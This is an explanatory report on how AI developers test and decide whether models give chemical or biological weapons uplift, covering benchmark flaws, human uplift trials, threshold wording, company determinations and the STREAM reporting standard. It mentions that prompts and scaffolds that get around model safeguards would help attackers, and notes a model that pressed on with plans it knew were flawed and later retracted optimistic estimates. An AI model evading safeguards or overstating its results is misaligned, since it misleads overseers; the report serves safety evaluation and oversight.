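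In a rule-out test, cheating and leaked questions make a model look more dangerous than it is, so a developer with an unwelcome high score has an incentive to blame one of them. That explanation is credible only if the developer can produce records of the cheating or show that the score drops on new questions.

### Which faults can a report cure?

A developer can fix some of these faults by publishing more detail. A reader who knows the number of questions, how they are grouped and the results of each run can calculate an interval, or check the developer's. The developer can also publish the marking rule, how it treated unfinished attempts, who the graders were and the conditions under which experts took the test. None of this information would help anyone make a weapon. Yet *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that OpenAI's report on o3 met,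 at least in part, only 11 of 20 applicable reporting criteria for one biology test.

Reporting can also show when and why a developer chose its pass mark, so readers can see whether it did so before the results came in, though they may still disagree with the choice. Readers can tell from an interval of 35 to 55 that a test was too small, but only more questions can narrow the interval.

Wrong answer keys, leaks and cheating are harder to deal with, because a developer can report only the ones it finds. It can say that two outside virologists checked all 100 answers and disputed four, or that the score fell by six points on new questions. If it publishes the questions for everyone to check, future models may train on them, which would spoil the test.

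Disclosing more about a saturated rule-out test cannot make it informative again. To find out more, the developer needs a harder test or a trial with people.

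## Do trials with people show whether a model helps someone build a weapon?

Heron's developer had to assume that a model that scored poorly on virology questions would be little use to a novice. A developer can test that assumption in an uplift trial by giving some novices the model and seeing whether they do better than novices without it. Such trials are uncommon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven major developers, with running one.

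### How a trial works

Developers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) used 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. For the trial in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon wanted people with a little training, so its biology participants needed one college course in a subject such as microbiology but could not have finished a biology degree. Most trials assign people to groups at random so that skill and motivation roughly even out, but in a group of eight or ten, one talented person can still shift the average.

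The control group normally has internet access, which Anthropic calls the most easily accessible alternative to a model. Keeping that group from using AI is difficult. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial run by the research group Active Site. Active Site blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search results, but four of the 76 people in the control group still admitted to using AI occasionally. A trial whose control group has no AI also fits the comparison in SB 53, while the Beam trial does not, because everyone in it had a model.

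*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a third condition, in which the model does the task alone, to show whether people are getting all they could from it. Often they are not, and in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models working alone frequently beat the novices using them.

Researchers can't ask participants to build a weapon, so they give them a proxy task, such as answering exam questions, writing a plan, or doing real laboratory work with harmless materials. Ideally, the graders don't know which group produced the work. Anthropic graded a written laboratory procedure with a 96-point marking guide that listed 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Amazon had at least two technical and two operational experts score each plan, and added another if their scores were far apart. Grading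 laboratory work depends less on opinion, because instruments can count living cells or check a DNA sequence.

The developer then calculates the uplift as either the difference between the two groups' results or their ratio. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement, which the evidence doesn't always support.

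### What the trials found

| Trial | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plan, up to two days | Average score 25% without the model, 63% with it |
| *LLM Novice Uplift*, several 2025 models | 57 novices | Eight sets of tasks on a computer | About 5% correct without AI, over 17% with it |
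| Hong and colleagues, several 2025 models | 153 novices | Laboratory work, eight weeks | 6.6% finished the core tasks without AI, 5.2% with it |
| Amazon, an unreleased model (published 2026) | 527 novices, about 140 of them in biology | Written plans | No material uplift in biology |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 28 biologists with doctorates, in three groups | Written laboratory procedure, 16 hours | Average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6 |

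#### Written work

The gains in OpenAI's trial were not statistically significant, but with 100 participants only a very large effect could have reached significance. A trial by the research organisation RAND also found no significant difference between how workable people's plans were with and without a language model. RAND concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, while OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024) warned that both conclusions might overstate the results, and noted that RAND had tested only whether people could produce a plan.

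Later models made a larger difference on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On one set of tasks, however, they scored 53%, while the control group scored 58%. Everyone had received the research paper that the task was based on, and the researchers suspect that this removed the model's main advantage, which was help finding the right information.

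Amazon set a rule in advance for what would count as "material uplift". On at least one measure, the model had to improve plans by at least 10% of the scoring scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures at once. The model also had to help both people writing a plan from scratch and people revising one. Only the results for radiological weapons met the rule. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and reports that the new version no longer exceeded the limits.

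Setting a rule in advance stops a developer from choosing a convenient standard after seeing the results. But Amazon's rule makes uplift hard to find. A model that greatly helped people write new plans but did nothing for people revising old ones would not have met it. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should lean towards false alarms, and they warn that strict corrections for multiple tests can hide real risks. Amazon's finding for biology is accurate under its own rule, but another developer could reasonably have chosen an easier rule to meet.

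Anthropic's 2026 trial was much smaller, with six people in the control group. Participants with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than that group, but none wrote a complete one. The best procedure had two critical errors, and Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if the average number of critical errors had been below 1.8. People using Claude Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those who had used its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial (6.6 against 5.6). The earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days, and the later ones over three. Either that difference or chance might explain why people did worse with the newer model, so comparisons between small trials can't reliably show whether one model is more dangerous than another.

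#### Laboratory work

The Active Site trial is the largest to test novices in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks based on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to work out which materials to use. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

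The researchers had chosen in advance, as their main result, the number of people who finished all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of 77 people in the AI group did, compared with five of 76 in the control group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to raising it to more than two and a half times the control group's.

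The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

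Other results suggest that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group. When the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. This is weaker evidence than the main result because they chose the analysis after the trial. Still, a company could accurately describe the same trial as showing either "no significant uplift" or "probably a modest uplift".

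### What does "five times" mean?

Suppose a trial finds that Heron makes novices five times as likely to succeed. Their success rate might have risen from 20% to 100%, or from 0.1% to 0.5%. In 1,000 attempts, the first increase would mean 800 more successes and the second would mean four more.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer ratios because they are easy to understand and allow comparisons between tasks with different scoring scales. Ratios also relate directly to risk. If the number of attempted attacks stays the same and each becomes five times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successful attacks rises fivefold, whatever the original chance was. But this applies only to the ratio in real attacks, and the ratio in a trial depends heavily on how hard the proxy task is.

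An easy task limits how large the ratio between the groups' scores can be. If the control group scores 25%, the ratio would be only four even if everyone using the model got a perfect score. Ho and Berg raised this problem about Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, where the level of concern was a fivefold ratio. Anthropic gave an alternative level, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but this may not help. If raw uplift means the difference between the groups' scores, the model group would have needed 105%. On that reading, the trial could not have reached either level if scores stopped at 100%.

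Anthropic also set a lower level, 2.8, below which it considered the risk acceptable. Claude Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, which Anthropic considered too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger. The ratio is sensitive to the score of the control group, which did not use the model. If that group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8.

A very hard task causes the opposite problem. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite as soon as one person with the model does. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat such a result as deserving the highest level of scrutiny, because the model may have made something newly possible. That is sensible if the control group is large, but with ten people in each group, one success against none could easily be luck.

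The ratio also depends on what the trial counts. In the Claude Opus 4 trial, the model group earned 2.53 times as many marks as the other group, but every participant in both groups made critical errors. If Anthropic had counted only plans without such errors, both groups would have scored zero and the trial would have shown no uplift. Partial marks are still informative, since a person who gets nearly everything right may fix the last error later, but the ratio of marks doesn't measure how much the model increases the chance of success.

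Some reports also confuse a ratio of odds with a ratio of success rates. *LLM Novice Uplift* says that novices with AI were 4.16 times "more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, making it roughly three and a half times as high. The two ratios differ more when success is more common. A rise from 50% to 80% quadruples the odds but makes success only 1.6 times as likely.

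A trial of one step may also give a different ratio from a trial of the whole process. If a model raises the chance of success at each of five independent steps from 50% to 75%, the ratio is 1.5 for each step but about 7.6 for completing all five, because the chance of doing so rises from about 3% to 24%. Real steps may not be independent, because a skilled person tends to do well at all of them. In the Active Site trial, the estimated ratio for finishing all three core tasks was 1.3, no higher than for a single typical task, though the interval was wide.

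Developers can avoid most of this confusion by publishing each group's result, the definition of success and the range of possible scores. Readers can then calculate the difference and the ratio.

### From the task to a weapon

A claim that a model does not help people build weapons requires an inference from a proxy task to actual weapon-building. The trials of 2025 models give a reason to doubt that written work is a good guide to laboratory work. Novices with AI did far better than those without it on computer tasks, but the laboratory trial, which used some of the same models, found no significant difference between the two groups in finishing the core work. The people and tasks also differed between the trials, so the laboratory setting may not explain the different results. Hong and colleagues have some evidence about why the models didn't help more in the laboratory. For the DNA task,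 models often gave people incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

Laboratory trials leave out parts of the process too. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. A real attacker would have to get these without attracting attention, and a model might help a lot with that or not at all. Participants also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. Amazon's written plans covered more of an attack, including acquiring materials and avoiding detection, but nobody carried them out, so no one could test the experts' estimates of whether they would work.

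Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking proxy tasks against each other. Researchers would measure how similar tasks are, and rely on a proxy only if it predicts how well people do at similar tasks. As an example of a minimum standard, they say the proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results. This would exclude poor proxies, but a task that passed could still leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Extrapolating from the most realistic safe task to an actual weapon would still require judgement.

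Forecasters who made that step expected the risk of an outbreak to rise by much less than the uplift in the trial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

### From the participants to an attacker

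The other inference is from how paid volunteers performed to what someone who wants to kill people could do. An attacker might work for years, recruit helpers and learn to use models well. Active Site's participants could work only during their sessions and weren't allowed to study at home. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, although that could have helped them work out why an experiment failed. Participants who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more practice alone would have changed the result.

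A trial might also overstate the danger. Most of Active Site's participants were undergraduates, half of them from biological subjects, and they attended nearly every session. Many would-be attackers would be less able or less persistent. When a trial uses models with their safety filters off, participants may also get more help than an ordinary user could. However, about 90% of the novices with AI in *LLM Novice Uplift* gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

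Averages can hide the most dangerous cases. If a model enables one novice in 100 to succeed and makes no difference to the rest, the average barely changes, but that one success might be enough for an attack. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the group's average to judge the model's effect on the laboratory procedure. In another trial, ten biologists with doctorates used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Even one plan would have counted as notable if graders had judged it both credible and substantially improved by the model, but no plan met both criteria. Looking for one exceptional plan suits the danger better, but a larger group has more chances to produce one, so the result depends on how many people take part.

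Trials may also test the wrong people. SecureBio expects the first attackers to be people who were already almost capable of an attack and needed only a little help. A trial of complete beginners could miss how much a model helps people like this. One of the organisers of the Active Site trial says, in an account published by METR (2026), that trials with teams of experts will be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

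### How much can a trial settle?

The Active Site trial supports SecureBio's view that laboratory trials are better evidence than benchmarks, because it changed what informed people believed. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted on average that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, and both figures were far too high. According to METR, several people then lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the range of forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably once people had seen the trial results and each other's forecasts. Benchmarks could not have shown that novices would still struggle in the laboratory even with models that outscored most virologists.

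Relying on trials is hardest to justify when they find no effect. SecureBio warns that readers may take a null result to mean "no risk" when the trial was unable to detect the risk. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. The upper end of Active Site's interval, 2.62, is somewhat reassuring because it is just below the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable in 2025. But Active Site had not chosen that limit in advance, and its trial covered only some of the steps needed to build a weapon.

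Even a good trial goes out of date. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. By late 2026, developers had released several more generations. If a trial finds that a model helps people, that model's more capable successors will probably help them too, unless better safeguards prevent it. But a finding that a model doesn't help may not hold for the next one, so the claim that a model "does not provide meaningful uplift" needs fresh evidence more often than the claim that it does.

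Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, according to METR. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, testing several models together, and using benchmarks in between. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to build a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Benchmarks are cheap, but there are few trials to build the formula from, and they used different tasks, people and measures. A formula based on written tasks alone would probably have predicted a much larger effect than Active Site found in its laboratory.

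Testing after release also depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake. A company that runs its model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows that the model is more dangerous than the company believed. But Beam's developer lets anyone download its model and can't take those copies back.

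## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed, and on what grounds?

A company usually can't wait for a laboratory trial before releasing a model, so someone has to decide on the evidence at hand. At Anthropic that person is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's safety framework. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, staff test several versions of the model, including the candidates for release, and collect results from automated tests, uplift trials, red-teaming and outside assessments. Subject-matter experts write up what they think the evidence shows, and colleagues comment on it. The officer then makes "the ultimate determination".

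No fixed rule converts scores into a decision at any of these steps. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the same person interprets the threshold and decides whether a model has reached it. The chief executive also signs the longer Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If the case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that competitors' models create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report.

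At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence first. The *Preparedness Framework* describes it as a group of company leaders from different departments. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership. Leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At both companies, then, the people who decide work for the business that wants to release the model.

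Both companies have since published separate documents to comply with the law, but the thresholds are largely the same as in their voluntary policies. Anthropic uses the same definition of each biological threshold in its policy and its legal compliance framework, and OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The wording of the voluntary thresholds therefore matters under the state laws too.

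### How the thresholds are worded

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* collects the members' biological thresholds. The table uses the forum's May 2025 wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's own wording from July 2026. It covers help for people without much training, where the three companies come closest to agreeing.

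| Developer | Who gets the help | How much help | What the help is for | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "significantly help" | Making or obtaining, and then deploying, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | No baseline given |
| OpenAI ("High") | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
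| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | "significantly assist", giving a "substantial increase" in ability | Causing a mass casualty event, through help with scientific protocols | No baseline given |

The same model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's if it helped a novice make a pathogen but was no help in spreading it. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to users' resources, not their training, so it might cover a skilled microbiologist with no money.

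The baseline also matters. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, from before ChatGPT existed. In May 2025 Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. Its July 2026 wording for this threshold omits the 2023 baseline and those assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed year stops the comparison from drifting. If each new model is compared only with what people can already get, each increase in danger may look small while the total keeps growing. But a fixed year becomes less realistic over time, and the forum treats the right baseline as an open question.

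Thresholds can also depend on adjectives that developers interpret differently. If a trial showed that Heron raised a novice's chance of making a pathogen from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, one developer could call that increase significant and another could call it trivial, without either being wrong about the trial. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticizes OpenAI's threshold for not specifying whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices (ten in 100,000) or all of them.

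The forum concedes most of this. Every threshold it collected uses "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and it acknowledges that developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much uplift is acceptable. It also says this subjectivity may make companies' results hard to compare, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough to show a model has reached the threshold. Because the forum is the companies' own trade group, a state would have trouble arguing that the thresholds are precise.

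### Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's "High"

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company could keep its existing safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. The results of the model's uplift trial were too close to the company's limit, so Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that includes filters on weapons-related answers and tighter security against theft of the model. It called this "a precautionary and provisional action" and explained that it had clearly ruled out the danger for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. Anthropic did not announce that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

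Under that policy, doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards. This is a sensible way to run a safety programme, since an attack could happen while the company waited for proof, but an outsider can infer little from the safeguards about what the company had found.

Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, examined eight developers' biology tests soon afterwards. They largely agreed with Anthropic's decision because the published evidence made the danger plausible, though they thought it fell well short of showing that models could enable amateurs to build weapons. They objected to how little a reader could check. Developers often didn't report how hard they had tried to elicit the model's abilities or who had done the red-teaming. Some secrecy keeps dangerous details from attackers, but Ho and Berg doubted that this explained all the gaps, and they noted that companies have an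 incentive to test or report too little. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

These critics could endorse the decision while taking most of the tests on trust. A reader needs much less evidence to accept "We cannot rule it out" than to accept that a model is dangerous or that it is safe.

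OpenAI acted similarly. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it described the safeguards it was preparing, as it recalls in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met its definition of the threshold, which was being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same approach to GPT-5 in August. Someone who saw only the label "High" could easily have thought OpenAI had found that these models met the threshold, when it was applying the label as a precaution.

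### The "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of its policy and wrote that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It gave biology as an example of what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high either, and a long laboratory trial that the company had supported hadn't settled the matter.

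Anthropic could apply its own safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and an uncertain finding turned out to be a weak argument for that.

Areas other than biology were also affected. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company published the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, rather than rely on those assessments alone.

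### Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In mid-2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for approved users and Claude Fable 5, which has more safeguards, for everyone else. It assessed the model against two chemical and biological weapons thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. CB-1 is the Anthropic threshold in the table above.

Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, so it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having the capability. The scores alone did not settle the question. On the two long virology tasks, the model scored 77%, just below Anthropic's cutoff, and 91%, above it. It easily passed the Virology Capabilities Test, but fell short of even the lower level of concern on a test of getting past DNA-screening systems. Anthropic said these results gave "some support" to its decision. It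 would have put the model in CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary, partly because it hadn't ruled out CB-1 for weaker models.

#### The harder call on new weapons

A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose absence now keeps most groups from developing a new weapon. Anthropic's policy defines parts of this test fairly concretely. The team using the model might have millions of dollars and several people with recent doctorates, the experts might number in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

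The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from an exercise about a crop disease. Three specialists in the relevant field and three other biologists each worked with an AI expert to design a way of protecting plants. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams is a very small sample, and because none worked without the model, the time saved is only the graders' estimate. Still, the result suggests that the model made specialist knowledge matter less, which is close to what CB-2 describes.

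However, reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas they considered new. It also carried out plans after noticing flaws in them, and later had to retract optimistic estimates. Anthropic could not test whether any of the biological designs would work. It gave less weight to the impressive results because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. Anthropic knows this pattern best from software engineering and expects it to hold in biology.

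These considerations are all relevant, but no rule sets how much each one counts. Another officer with the same file could have given the crop exercise more weight and decided that the model had crossed the threshold. The definition also makes "not crossed" easier to defend, because CB-2 requires help with the whole path from design to deployment, so one weak stage is a reason to say that the model falls short.

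#### What a change of wording can do

Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold on May 26, shortly before the release. The corresponding threshold in May 2025, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it, covered models that could "substantially uplift" weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes, for instance by "substantially accelerating existing processes". Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That finding might well have counted as crossing the threshold under the 2025 wording.

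Anthropic said it revised the threshold to match it more closely to the threat it was worried about, and the timing doesn't prove any other motive. Replacing a scarce expert and speeding up an existing team are different dangers, and a company could reasonably decide that only one of them should trigger its strongest response. But a finding that a model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" therefore depends on the version of the policy as well as on the model.

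The company added safeguards anyway. It gave Fable 5 new filters that restrict advanced biology research, and set up a programme to give approved users access to those abilities. It judged the catastrophic risk from new weapons to be "low, but higher than for any previous model". In practice, the company based the safeguards on its concern about the model, and the official determination mattered less than its place in the policy suggests.

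Anthropic also accepts that when the necessary safeguards are already in place, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer then has little effect on its assessment of the risk. That makes sense for a safety team with limited time, but a state that wants the public to know what a model can do may find that Anthropic explains less as the model gets more dangerous.

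### Later determinations

In later cards, Anthropic reached the same two results in slightly different words. It wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but not CB-2. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it went further and judged that the model "has" CB-1 capabilities, but that it fell short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty". The card's summary describes CB-1 as the ability to "meaningfully help" someone synthesise a known weapon, whereas the threshold itself requires the model to "significantly help" and includes deploying the weapon. The difference may be only loose drafting, but the summary would lead readers to think the threshold is lower than the one in the policy.

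An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but says the decision relied too much on subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten experts.

Developers sometimes announce that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did for hacking in 2026 with a model it called Astra. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On August 7, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By September 1 the company had run more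 evaluations, and it wrote in *Path to Astra*, "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold.

OpenAI moved from doubt to a positive finding in 25 days, while Anthropic spent more than a year treating models as if they might help with known weapons. One likely reason is that a developer can let a model attack real software in an isolated network and see whether the attack works, but nobody can run the equivalent test with a pathogen. To apply the hacking threshold, OpenAI still has to judge how many systems count as "many" and which ones are well protected.

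### Why the frameworks keep changing

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had stricter written rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The policy also specified tests in advance and called for a safety buffer. A year later Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its methods. In October 2024 it replaced the prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

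Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separated what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standards alone. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky wrote that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had revised version 3 four times by July 8. In the July edition, it settled a dispute about the threshold for automating AI research by specifying that a model does not cross it if overall progress is steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

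Constantin (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI, too, was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold.

The developers have good reasons for keeping this discretion. Anthropic argues that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one. Most biology benchmarks are saturated, which supports this argument. Flexible rules also let a company act on a worrying sign that no test was designed to catch, as Anthropic did with its new biology filters.

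The company can change the threshold as well as decide whether a model has crossed it, so "below our threshold" may not mean the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2024. SB 53's rule on publishing material changes helps a little, because a careful reader can at least find out which wording applied. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would eventually like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

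### What kind of statement is a determination?

The announcements differ in what they commit the company to, and in what would prove them wrong.

| Statement | Example | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| "We are applying these safeguards" | Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | Records showing that the filters or security measures were not in place |
| "We treat the model as having this capability" | Claude Opus 5, CB-1 | Evidence that the company gave it weaker safeguards than it requires for such models |
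| "We cannot rule it out" | Astra, August 7 | Evidence in the company's hands that clearly excluded the danger |
| "The model meets the threshold" | Astra, September 1 | Proof that the successes behind the finding were errors, or did not match the definition |
| "The model does not cross the threshold" | Claude Mythos 5, CB-2 | A team using the model to do what the threshold describes |

"We are applying safeguards" describes what a company is doing, so an inspector with access to the company's systems could check it without knowing any virology. But it is the least informative statement about the model, because a company may apply safeguards out of caution, to satisfy a customer, or because a weaker model already had them.

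"We cannot rule it out" is a statement about the company's evidence. Someone could check it by reading that evidence, but they would also need to know how much the company requires to rule out a danger. A company that had run no tests could truthfully say the same of any model, so the statement means little without an account of what the testers tried.

"The model does not cross the threshold" is a conclusion about the world, so unlike a claim about safeguards, it could be wrong even if every record in the company's files was accurate. The clearest disproof would be the very event everyone is trying to prevent.

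Anthropic's policy draws a similar line. Its list of what a Risk Report must contain puts evaluations, their results and the safeguards in place under "Factual information". It puts whether a model has crossed a threshold under "Risk analyses", along with the company's reasoning and its view of whether the benefits justify the risk. The division is imperfect because the factual list also includes a discussion of how effective the safeguards are, and a company's headings don't bind a court. But a developer challenging a disclosure law could point out that it had classed its threshold determinations as analysis before any lawsuit began.

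## Can anyone outside the company check the finding?

Anthropic's policy counts evaluation results as factual information, yet most readers of a system card have no way to confirm them. Suppose a second team wants to check that Heron answered 45 of 100 virology questions correctly. It would need:

- the same version of Heron, with the same safeguards on or off;
- the 100 questions;
- the elicitation setup, meaning the prompts, tools, token limit and number of attempts;
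- the grading rules, including the answer key;
- the raw outputs, meaning everything Heron wrote during the test.

The team could regrade the test without running the model if it had the questions, the grading rules and the raw outputs. If it also had the model and the setup, it could repeat the whole test and should get a score close to 45.

Developers usually keep most of this to themselves. Publishing the questions could spoil the test, and some of them describe dangerous work. Raw outputs from a biology test may contain answers that the developer's filters are meant to block. Prompts and scaffolds can be commercially valuable, and the ones that get around safeguards would help attackers. For the same reason, a developer won't share a version of its model without safeguards, although that is often the version it tested.

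These are good reasons, but the same secrecy would protect a company that tested badly or published only its most reassuring results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. They propose a reporting standard that would help outsiders notice what a report leaves out.

### What STREAM requires

STREAM is a list of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark results on chemical and biological risks. They cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and marked it, how they elicited the model's abilities, the model's score, what they compared the score with, and how the company interpreted the results. Each criterion has a minimum standard and a higher one for full credit. On elicitation, a developer meets the minimum by listing its methods. For full credit, it must describe them in detail, including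 how it designed the prompts, how many tokens the model could use and what data went into any fine-tuning. McCaslin and colleagues don't think a report gives outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny if it misses full credit on even one criterion.

A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as AISI, and publishes that body's statement about them. The public still doesn't see the evidence, but it no longer has to rely only on the company's word.

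For threshold determinations, the standard requires the developer to state what results would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered those conditions before testing. In the standard's invented example, a company tells British and American government testers in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is an uplift of 30 percentage points among novices. Under a rule like that, an outsider with the results could check the determination by counting how many conditions were met, but this wouldn't show that the company was right to require 30 points or three conditions.

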